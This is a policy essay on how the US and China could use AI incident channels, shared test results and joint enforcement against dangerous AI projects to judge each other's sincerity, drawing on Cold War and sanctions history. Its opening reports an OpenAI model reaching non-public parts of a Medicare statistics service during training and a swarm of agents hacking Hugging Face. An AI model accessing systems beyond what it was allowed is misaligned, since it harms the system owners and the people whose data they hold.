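Two American incidents from the summer of 2026 show how hard it is to draw the line. In June, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training exercise, although OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model accessed individual patients' records. Lim and Kok recount that in July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI.

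Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, would define an AI incident as the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system that endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The Medicare case probably wouldn't meet this definition, and the Hugging Face attack could be argued either way. Washington could have defended its silence about either, so Beijing couldn't have concluded much from it.

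Karson and Koh wrote their provisional recommendations after the May summit, before the two governments agreed on the channel. They recommend a narrow, formally recognised bilateral channel for sharing technical facts about common dangers such as theft by nonstate actors, malfunctions and loss of control. Officials would not use it to assign blame, exchange intelligence or argue about AI policy. They would use other channels to deal with attacks that clearly came from one of the two states. Regular exchanges between emergencies would keep the channel working.

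They would put civilians in charge, because military contacts are especially likely to break down when relations worsen. The State Department could lead for the United States, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's lead AI regulator. One model is the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has a State Department director and a military officer as deputy. An AI version could take its deputy from the technical agency.

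The existing lines between the two governments have a poor record. Chinese officials didn't answer American calls after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after two aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A call on the defence ministries' telephone link requires 48 hours' notice, which is longer than the 36 hours that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would give a government to acknowledge a complaint.

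Karson and Koh also want warnings to be voluntary. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a piece by the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, instead calls for agreement on what to report, how quickly and with what information, and on how to respond when a government fails to report.

A voluntary warning is a stronger signal than a mandatory one, because no rule forced the government to send it. But if reporting is mandatory, a government's silence is more revealing once discovered, because it can no longer say that it had a choice. The best arrangement might be a short list of incidents that both governments must report, such as the theft of a model above an agreed level of capability, with everything else left to their discretion. This would also be easier to negotiate than a complete system of grades.

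A duty to warn would be fair only if governments knew what was happening inside their companies. Karson and Koh admit that both countries' domestic reporting systems are underdeveloped, but they think it would be a mistake to wait for them to mature. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan also lacks a role for the private sector. If a Chinese laboratory hid a theft from Beijing, Washington could think Beijing was insincere when it simply didn't know about the theft. Domestic reporting rules would therefore make it easier to interpret a government's failure to warn.

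### Test results and observers

A government can also reveal what it knows about its models before anything goes wrong. Bessent expects the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. Singer suggests starting with "red teams", groups of testers who try to make a model misbehave so its developer can fix the problem.

Both types of government would share methods like these. Even one that planned to exploit its partner would want the partner's models to be well tested, since a dangerous model could harm people anywhere. A shared view of the danger doesn't prove much either. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. This is good evidence that Chinese scientists take the risks seriously, but it doesn't show what Beijing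 would do about a client.

Sharing bad results reveals more about a government's motives. Suppose Chinese tests found that a popular Chinese model, already in use abroad, could help a small team design a pathogen. Telling Washington would hurt the company's sales and give American officials an argument for banning the model, so a government that cared more about its influence than about the danger would keep the result to itself.

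A government can mislead the other side by choosing which test results to share. It might run ten tests and share only the seven with reassuring results. To prevent this, the two governments could agree in advance which tests to run on which models, and exchange every result. Each would then notice a missing result and could reasonably assume the worst, so hiding a bad one would gain little.

Observers are harder to manage than documents because they may notice something their host never meant to show. But the host still decides which buildings they enter and when.

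### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In 1986 the Soviet Union let American scientists install seismometers near its main nuclear test site. The US government had refused to join Gorbachev's testing halt, arguing that nobody could adequately verify a test ban. In May the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near both countries' test sites. By July American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the Soviet site, and they later added two more stations.

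This was a real concession from a government that had long treated foreign inspectors as spies. It was also harder for an insincere government to make. A Soviet government that kept its word had no tests to hide during the halt, but one that planned small secret tests would have risked exposure, because nearby instruments can pick up explosions too weak for distant ones to identify.

The stations provided less evidence about whether the halt would last. When the Soviet Union resumed testing, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during the tests because its military didn't want foreigners measuring its weapons at close range. Still, the Americans knew when their instruments were off, and the data they did collect showed that seismic waves travel very well through the region's rock, which strengthened the case that scientists could detect small explosions there.

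Washington was slower to give Soviet scientists access near the American test site in Nevada. In 1988 each government measured one of the other's nuclear explosions at the test site itself. In 1990 they ratified a 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground tests. The private stations probably helped make this thinkable, but nobody can say how much, because the INF Treaty had brought inspectors into both countries in the meantime.

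Seismometers were acceptable for monitoring nuclear tests partly because they recorded little besides the movement of the ground. Similarly limited meters might work for AI. In data centres that rent computing power to foreign customers, they could record whether thousands of chips were working together on one large training run, without recording what was being trained. If Beijing accepted such meters, Chinese firms would find it harder to serve a forbidden client in secret. If it then asked to turn them off whenever one particular customer was using the building, Washington would have reason to suspect that customer.

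### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States has also told a rival how to make its weapons safer. In the early 1960s it began fitting nuclear weapons in Europe with permissive action links, locks that prevent a weapon's use until someone enters a code. In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech, partly so that Moscow would hear about them and consider adopting them.

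McNaughton's speech was sensible policy but weak evidence of goodwill, because Washington stood to gain whatever its intentions were. Even an aggressive United States would have wanted to avoid a war started by a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders. The speech also revealed little, since McNaughton explained an idea and not a design.

Later cases were harder. When Chinese experts sought American help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared that explaining them would reveal too much about American warheads. After 2001, Washington helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but withheld the locks. Pakistani officials also worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

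The same difference would matter with AI. Washington could safely advise Beijing to store its most dangerous models so that no single employee could copy them, but showing Chinese engineers how a particular American laboratory does this might help someone break in. If Washington offered finished security software, Chinese officials could suspect a back door, just as the Pakistanis had. Offering the software would show very little trust in Beijing, which would show considerable trust in Washington by installing it.

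### The fear of leaks

Supporters of more openness expect it to prevent dangerous mistakes. Under the parallel approach that MacCarthy and Schonander take from Sheehan, experts from both governments would update each other regularly and might also promise to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happens. Sun thinks agreed contact points and emergency procedures would help each side establish the facts and the other's intentions early in a crisis.

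In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, sincere governments recover from a misreading if both can see that it occurred, which supports the use of talks, incident warnings and transparency. An incident channel could carry the evidence, such as server records showing that a shipment or a break-in was an accident.

But officials worry that openness would help a rival catch up. On 8 September 2026 three US government agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models, probably with Beijing's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. An official who believed it would hesitate to discuss how American companies test their models. Singer therefore argues that neither side should explain how it gets models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge that could increase the danger in fields like biology. American developers would help Washington decide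 what else to withhold. Their expertise would be useful, but they also have an interest in hiding their own failures.

Leaks are a serious worry in exchanges about how models work, but much less so in third-party enforcement. There, a government can best show sincerity by disclosing which foreign projects rent its companies' computers, which orders it has issued, and which firms have ignored them. Beijing could tell Washington that a Chinese cloud firm had served a banned client without revealing anything about how to build a better model. Such information can still expose trade secrets and intelligence sources, so each side would probably want to start with cases where the evidence comes from ordinary company records.

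### Talks as a bargaining chip

The other objection is that a government might use the talks to extract concessions. In May 2026 a commentary from Fudan University noted that trade negotiators were now coordinating the AI discussions, and expected the discussions to lean towards export controls. The first talks did take place within the trade consultations just before Xi's visit, according to China Media Group's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026).

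MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls off the agenda. They also don't want Washington to use the talks to press China to restrict its open-source models, a demand Beijing would see as an attempt to hold back its industry. Singer rejects any trade of chips for safety. An accident report, like any other safety measure, would also lose most of its value as evidence if Beijing traded it for chips.

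Karson and Koh accept that China has demanded concessions for taking part in earlier arrangements. They think the best protection is for both governments to feel about equally threatened, so that neither can gain by demanding concessions to keep the channel open. They see some signs of this in China's 2025 emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and in Washington, where Anthropic's Mythos model seems to have changed minds.

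But a government can feel threatened and still walk out of talks when it is angry. Beijing cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. It showed more patience in November 2026, when Xi met Trump three days after the new American chip curbs and urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That is only mild evidence of sincerity, because China was hosting the summit and snubbing a guest would have hurt it. Washington would have learned far more if Beijing had reported a serious failure at a Chinese laboratory that week, despite having a good excuse to say nothing.

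## Shared interdictions as tests of sincerity

In a shared interdiction, Washington and Beijing would act together to stop the shipments, services or payments that feed a forbidden AI project. Each government would see how the other acts when enforcement requires a sacrifice, which it cannot learn from talks and promises. How much each learns depends mostly on whose project they stop.

### From a tip to a joint account

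The imaginary company from earlier trains a dangerous model on American and Chinese chips in a country friendly to Beijing. An operation against it would probably begin with a tip. For example, Washington might tell Beijing that a Chinese reseller has delivered 3,000 chips to a warehouse the company rents. This would show that Washington cares enough about the case to give up intelligence for it. But Chinese officials would wonder how Washington knew, and if Beijing were insincere, it could warn the company. If the company emptied the warehouse the next morning, Washington would suspect Beijing, although the reseller or an American official could also have leaked the news.

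The two governments would then have to agree on the target and on who does what. Even close allies negotiate over this. When the United States and Britain agreed in September 2026 to work together against online scam centres, they promised to run parallel investigations and discuss which country should bring which case (Greig, 2026, *US, Britain to coordinate on scam center takedowns*). Rivals could also learn about each other from such a discussion. If Beijing argued for an order that spared the company's cloud accounts, Washington would learn that somebody in Beijing valued the company. An insincere Beijing would know this, so it might agree to the target at once and protect it later.

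Next, both governments would cut the company off. Cloud firms can close accounts within hours, so a delay of several days would need explaining. An export ban blocks new chips but leaves the company with those it already has. Banks can freeze an account quickly, but the company may have others. This step reveals the most about each government's sincerity, because each now gives up business or influence. Whichever government acts first also takes a risk, since the other could hold back and pick up the customers. Issuing both sets of orders in the same hour would reduce that risk.

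Finally, the governments would write a joint account of the orders each had issued, what those orders stopped and what got through. Signing it would make it harder for Beijing to deny its role to the host government later. Each side would also have to admit its own failures. Otherwise, both could take credit for a success and blame each other for a failure.

### The target decides how much an operation reveals

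Suppose again that Washington is 40% confident that Beijing is sincere. Washington proposes an operation against a criminal group that attacks both countries, a neutral firm that neither government cares about, or the imaginary company, which is Beijing's client. The percentages in the second and third columns are illustrative guesses, and the rest are calculated using Bayes' rule.

| Target | Sincere partners that would act | Insincere partners that would act | Washington's confidence if Beijing acts | Washington's confidence if Beijing refuses |
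|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Criminal group hostile to both** | 98% | 90% | 42% | 12% |
| **Neutral firm** | 90% | 60% | 50% | 14% |
| **Beijing's client** | 70% | 20% | 70% | 20% |

In the last row, 28 of the 40 sincere partners and 12 of the 60 insincere ones would act, so 70% of those that act are sincere. Both types are less likely to act than in the earlier example, where Beijing only had to order Chinese firms to drop the company. Here it would also have to work openly with Washington against a friend.

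Only the operation against the client lifts Washington's confidence above the 60% it needs to join the larger effort. Joint action against criminals barely raises that confidence, because almost any government would help remove criminals who attack its citizens. It would take ten such operations to reach 60% even if each were separate evidence, and they aren't separate because one selfish motive explains them all.

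Two operations against neutral firms would be enough if the firms had little in common, and a government could use them to prepare for the harder request. If Beijing acted against one neutral firm, Washington's confidence would rise to 50%. It would then rise to 78% if Beijing also acted against its own client, or fall to 27% if Beijing refused. Even 27% is higher than the 20% that would result if Washington had asked for action against the client first and Beijing had refused.

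Who names the target also matters, because Beijing may offer up a client it has already decided to abandon. Washington would learn more from Beijing's response to a name on an American list. Similarly, Beijing would learn little from American help against a Chinese-speaking fraud gang, and much more if Washington closed a laboratory that American investors had paid for in an allied country.

### What the Brookings–Tsinghua essays propose

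The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019 (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). Four participants have written essays on whether the U.S. and Chinese governments could coordinate to stop non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals, from misusing AI.

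Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, thinks the United States and China could cooperate against such actors, because the two countries have most of the best models and largest computing clusters and both fear attacks on their infrastructure. He first proposes common safety guidelines for models, which would prevent "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker looks for the least restrictive system in either country. Second, the governments could tell each other who has tried to misuse models, what those people asked for and what they seemed to want. Third, they could set up an emergency line, similar to the incident channel, to find out whether an attack that seemed to come from the other government actually came from criminals or terrorists.

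Qi Haotian, replying to Chan, agrees that cooperation is achievable but sets three conditions. It should deal with specific dangers, such as AI-assisted break-ins or the design of pathogens, without waiting for agreement on political values. It should proceed in small, separate pieces, so that officials build trust by working together. And it should not hold back poorer countries' development. The last condition would limit the choice of neutral targets, because Washington might see a start-up in a developing country as an easy case while everyone else sees it as a victim.

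Zheng Lefeng also considers cooperation feasible, since neither country would have to restrain its own AI, but thinks it wouldn't be enough. The rules that kept nuclear weapons from terrorists depended on scarce materials, on governments that policed their own companies and on a shared view that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. AI models are cheap and easy to copy, so attackers can move to whichever country regulates least. Zheng therefore wants the two governments to agree on red lines and take them to the United Nations. Zheng's objection is serious where criminals use a model that anyone can download, but has less force where a company trains a new model on thousands of advanced chips, because few firms make those chips.

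Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings is the most doubtful of the four. Laboratories and computers don't have the large, distinctive sites that made older kinds of arms control easier. He supports Chan's proposals but expects such efforts to work only if the major powers stop using advanced technologies against one another. He even suggests that China and Taiwan need a settlement they can both accept.

None of the four proposes a shared interdiction, though the exchange of information about attackers that Chan proposes is close to the first step of one. They also write mainly about actors whom both governments already want to stop. Qi is probably right that officials would develop useful habits by working together on such cases, but they would learn little about what either government would do for a client.

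### Police raids and pirate patrols

The United States and China are not known to have carried out a joint operation against an AI project, or against a crime they targeted because it used AI. The nearest case is an April 2026 raid on online fraudsters in Dubai. The fraudsters befriended or romanced people and persuaded them to put money into fake cryptocurrency investments.

The IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026) credits the result to unprecedented cooperation between the FBI, the Dubai police and China's Ministry of Public Security. The Dubai police led the operation and made 275 of the arrests, and Thai police made the other. The operation closed at least nine scam centres. But the American announcement does not explain what the Chinese ministry contributed, or whether the fraudsters used AI. In Xinhua's *China-U.S. law enforcement cooperation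 yields tangible results* (2026), the ministry gives the same number of arrests and is equally vague about who did what, so an outside observer can't tell whether Beijing supplied key evidence or only agreed to be named.

Both governments would have wanted these centres closed anyway. The FBI has linked many scam compounds to Chinese criminal groups but has found no evidence that the Chinese government directs them, according to China National News' *"Chinese criminal enterprises" linked to "scam compounds throughout Southeast Asia and beyond"*. The FBI's co-deputy director, Andrew Bailey, said the groups choose victims without regard to citizenship. The raid therefore belongs in the first row of the table. It may still be useful as a rehearsal, since Xiao lists AI-enabled fraud among the areas where the two governments could cooperate.

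The raid was part of a wider arrangement. *Exclusive-Under Patel, FBI forges unprecedented law enforcement ties with China, Russia* (Winter, 2026) describes four US–China working groups, on cyber fraud, violent crimes against children, drugs and fugitives. FBI Director Kash Patel said that Chinese officers come to the United States one month and American agents go to China the next. An internal memo credited the Chinese ministry with helping in operations against Chinese pharmaceutical companies, which led to nine arrests and the closure of two chemical plants.

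Acting against Chinese companies is better evidence of Beijing's sincerity than acting against fraudsters in Dubai, but Beijing also had a trade incentive to do it. In late 2025 Washington had halved its fentanyl tariff on Chinese goods after Beijing promised to act against the chemicals used to make the drug. Beijing might have closed two plants to keep that bargain even if it was insincere, so the closures are weaker evidence than they would have been without the tariff.

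Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times (*“前所未有”！涉及中国，FBI局长最新表态*, 2026) that Chinese and US police have moved from exchanging information to limited joint operations, but that this cooperation shrinks when Washington puts more pressure on China. If he is right, a pause in cooperation could be a response to new chip controls rather than evidence of how Beijing views the criminals.

The American and Chinese navies have cooperated in a similar way against Somali pirates. In December 2008, after pirates had attacked Chinese ships, China sent two destroyers and a supply ship to the Gulf of Aden. The United States set up a multinational task force against piracy the following month, but China never joined it. Chinese warships escorted their own convoys, and Chinese officers met American and European officers in Bahrain to prevent their patrols from interfering with each other. The American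 and Chinese navies held a small joint exercise in 2012. Recorded attacks by Somali pirates fell from 237 in 2011 to 15 in 2013, partly because merchant ships had begun carrying armed guards.

The anti-piracy patrols worked with very little trust, which is encouraging for parallel enforcement against AI-using criminals. However, they were poor evidence of Chinese intentions, because an insincere China would also have sent ships. The pirates threatened China's trade, and the deployment gave its navy its first long experience of distant operations, which an insincere China would have valued even more. In 2017 China opened its first overseas military base in nearby Djibouti, where the United States already had one.

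### The Soviet warning about South Africa

On 6 August 1977 a Soviet representative delivered a message from Leonid Brezhnev to President Jimmy Carter. In it, Brezhnev said that a Soviet satellite had detected what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari Desert, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* (2006). The Soviet Union also warned Britain, France and West Germany.

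The Americans were slow to confirm the tip. Two days later, Acting Secretary of State Christopher told Carter in *South African Nuclear Development* (1977) that the United States had no evidence of a test site. *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*, a History News Network summary of a British newspaper account, suggests that the Americans already had similar satellite pictures. If they did, Christopher seems not to have known. The State Department's *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977) informed the French foreign minister that, by 14 August, American intelligence had confirmed that the site existed and had many features of an underground test facility.

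Washington then brought in Britain, France and West Germany, and pressed South Africa to assure them that it had no nuclear explosives and would not develop or test any. Moscow took no part because it had no diplomatic relations with South Africa. The two superpowers had stopped the test, but the project continued, and South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s. American intelligence had judged in August 1977 that the country's entry into the nuclear club could be delayed but not prevented.

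Washington could check with its own satellites that Moscow's warning about the South African site was accurate, but the warning was much weaker evidence that Moscow was sincere. South Africa was hostile to the Soviet Union and had commercial and nuclear ties with the West, so Moscow lost nothing by naming it, and even an insincere Soviet Union would have welcomed the embarrassment to the United States.

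Senior White House officials were nonetheless impressed that Brezhnev had written privately and in a reasonable tone instead of simply denouncing South Africa and its Western suppliers in public, according to NZPA's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*. Their praise was generous, because the Soviet news agency TASS had published the allegations only two days after the message arrived. TASS also accused the United States, Israel and NATO countries of helping South Africa, as the State Department's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977) recounts.

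Washington's response was more informative than Moscow's tip because Washington was pressing a friendly government, South Africa, to give up the test. But American diplomats were also trying to protect South Africa. A conference against apartheid was about to open in Lagos, and they feared that without public assurances from South Africa they could not hold off demands for extreme measures against it.

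### When a patron acts against its client

Russia did something similar for Syria in 2013. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people that August, President Obama threatened to bomb Syrian government forces. On 14 September, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Russia supplied armoured trucks to move them to the coast, and Danish and Norwegian ships carried them away with an escort that included Russian and Chinese warships. An American ship destroyed about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous chemicals at sea. The last declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014.

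This operation deserved much less weight as a test of sincerity than its place in the bottom row of the table would imply. It appears to be the most revealing kind because Russia made its own client surrender a valuable weapon. But the deal also saved that client from American air strikes, so even an insincere Russia would have had good reason to accept it.

Syria had kept part of its chemical weapons programme. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the United Nations and the international chemical weapons watchdog concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. Russia vetoed renewing their mandate. After the government fell in December 2024, the watchdog estimated that more than 100 sites might have been connected to the programme, several times as many as Syria had declared.

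It remains unclear whether Russian officials knew in 2013 that Syria was hiding part of its chemical weapons programme. If they believed Syria had deceived them, they would have had reason to help the investigators, but Russia later protected Syria from investigation. In an AI case, Beijing might similarly hand over a company's registered data centre and then block any search for a second one. Washington should therefore give Beijing more credit for consenting to later inspections than for the handover.

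China's treatment of North Korea in 2017 is the better example of a patron accepting a loss. In February, China suspended imports of North Korean coal for the rest of the year. As North Korea tested long-range missiles and its largest nuclear bomb, China voted for UN resolutions that banned most of the country's main exports and limited its fuel imports. China's imports from North Korea fell by 88% in 2018, according to Chinese customs figures.

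Beijing had selfish reasons for this as well. President Trump was threatening war on China's border, and Washington had begun to punish Chinese banks and companies that dealt with North Korea. China also avoided endangering the North Korean government and kept supplying crude oil by pipeline. Enforcement weakened after Kim Jong Un began meeting foreign leaders in 2018. UN experts reported illegal coal shipments to Chinese waters, and in 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions on North Korea, which had kept its weapons throughout.

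The episode showed that Beijing, under heavy pressure, would hurt a client but would not risk the client's collapse. In an AI case, Beijing might well stop selling chips to a friendly government's laboratory, yet refuse any step that could bring the government down. Washington would do better to ask for the laboratory's closure than for measures against the whole country, because Beijing could be sincere and still agree only to the closure.

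### Exposed sources

Even a carefully worded tip can reveal how the sender gathers intelligence. Brezhnev's message did not explain how Moscow had found the site, but an American intelligence official soon guessed that the Soviet Union had new high-resolution satellite cameras, made in East Germany. The recipient's reply can also reveal what it doesn't know. In a draft reply, Christopher's *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* (1977), American officials asked for the site's coordinates, size and layout, presumably so that they could aim their own satellites. Any Soviet reader would have inferred that the Americans had not found the site yet.

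Personal contact also carries a risk of spying. Jeff Crocker, a former FBI supervisor, told Winter that police visits were "great cover" for Chinese and Russian spies. Patel replied that the FBI vets and watches its visitors, and that it shares information only about the four agreed kinds of crime. Those precautions make the risk manageable in fraud cases. It would be harder to contain in joint work on AI, because the people best able to trace a training run also know how American or Chinese data centres work.

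Washington needs the most confidence in Beijing to join the operations from which it would learn the most about Beijing's sincerity. With a gain of 4 from success and a loss of 6 from betrayal, it needs 60% confidence to join. Against criminals whom Beijing also wants to stop, the loss might be only 1, which would lower the threshold to 20%. But if Washington revealed a secret source inside the company, and Beijing passed this on to its client, the loss might be 9, which would raise the threshold to 69%. At 40% confidence, Washington could justify joining only the operation against the criminals, where it would learn almost nothing about Beijing's sincerity because Beijing already wants to stop them.

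Washington can escape this by testing Beijing without revealing secrets, asking it to act against a client whose purchases already appear in company filings or newspaper reports. If that reduced the possible loss to 2, the threshold would be 33%, low enough for Washington to proceed. If Beijing acted, Washington's confidence would rise to 70%, just enough to share a sensitive source in the next case. Beijing could also check the public records itself instead of taking Washington's word.

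### Who chooses the targets

Either government could use joint enforcement to shut down projects run by its rival's friends while sparing those run by its own. Chinese experts have already raised this worry about AI safety in general. According to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May 2026 that China would not accept risk assessments or compliance rules defined by the United States alone. She also warned against treating AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models and cloud services.

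Giving each government a veto over targets would make joint enforcement safe for both, but neither would learn much about the other's sincerity. Each would veto action against its own clients, leaving only criminal and rogue projects that neither government backs.

Washington and Beijing could instead trade, each shutting down one of its own clients at the same time. Both sincere and insincere governments would be more likely to agree to this, because each would get something it wanted. If the trade raised the share of sincere partners that would act against a client from 70% to 90%, and the share of insincere ones from 20% to 40%, Washington's confidence in its partner's sincerity after a successful trade would be 60% instead of 70%. A trade therefore makes action more likely but provides weaker evidence of sincerity. That seems acceptable for a first case, when a flat refusal would do the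 most damage.

A rule written in advance would be better still. The governments might agree to act against any unlicensed training run above a certain size, whoever owns it. Beijing could then judge Washington by whether it applied the rule to American-backed projects. Stopping equal numbers of Chinese-backed and American-backed projects would be a poor measure of fairness, since one side may back more of the dangerous projects, and a quota would protect some of them.

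Third countries would have their own objections to joint enforcement. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua insists that US–China cooperation on AI should not become a "G2" that runs the world's affairs. The Dubai raid suggests one solution, because the local police led it on their own territory. This also spared the Americans and Chinese from taking orders from each other. It would not work where the host government protects the project.

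### When an operation fails

Suppose Beijing has acted against one client and Washington is now 70% confident that it is sincere. The two governments plan a second operation, but the target moves its chips to another country the night before. Such operations might fail 30% of the time with a sincere partner, through bad luck or leaks elsewhere, and 80% of the time with an insincere one. Washington's confidence would then fall to 47%, below the 60% it needs to continue. This one failure would undo most of the confidence gained from Beijing's first action, even though nearly a third of operations with a sincere partner would fail too.

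Washington could also misjudge what had gone wrong, as the South African case shows. About eight months after the discovery in the Kalahari, American intelligence agencies admitted in *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures* that they were still far from certain what the South Africans were doing. If the superpowers had quarrelled over whether their pressure had worked, neither could have proved it was right.

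If both sides agree before the operation to keep records, those records would limit the damage if it fails. They might cover when each government issued its orders, who knew about the orders and when each cloud firm closed its accounts. If 90% of sincere partners but only 30% of insincere ones could produce clean records after a failure, seeing clean records would raise Washington's confidence that its partner is sincere from 47% to 72%.

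The records would need to come from companies and banks as well as officials, because an insincere government could write a false account afterwards. Both governments would also have to accept that some failures will stay unexplained. Their first operation should therefore be one whose failure they could recover from. The target should matter to somebody but be unable to finish a dangerous model before the governments tried again.
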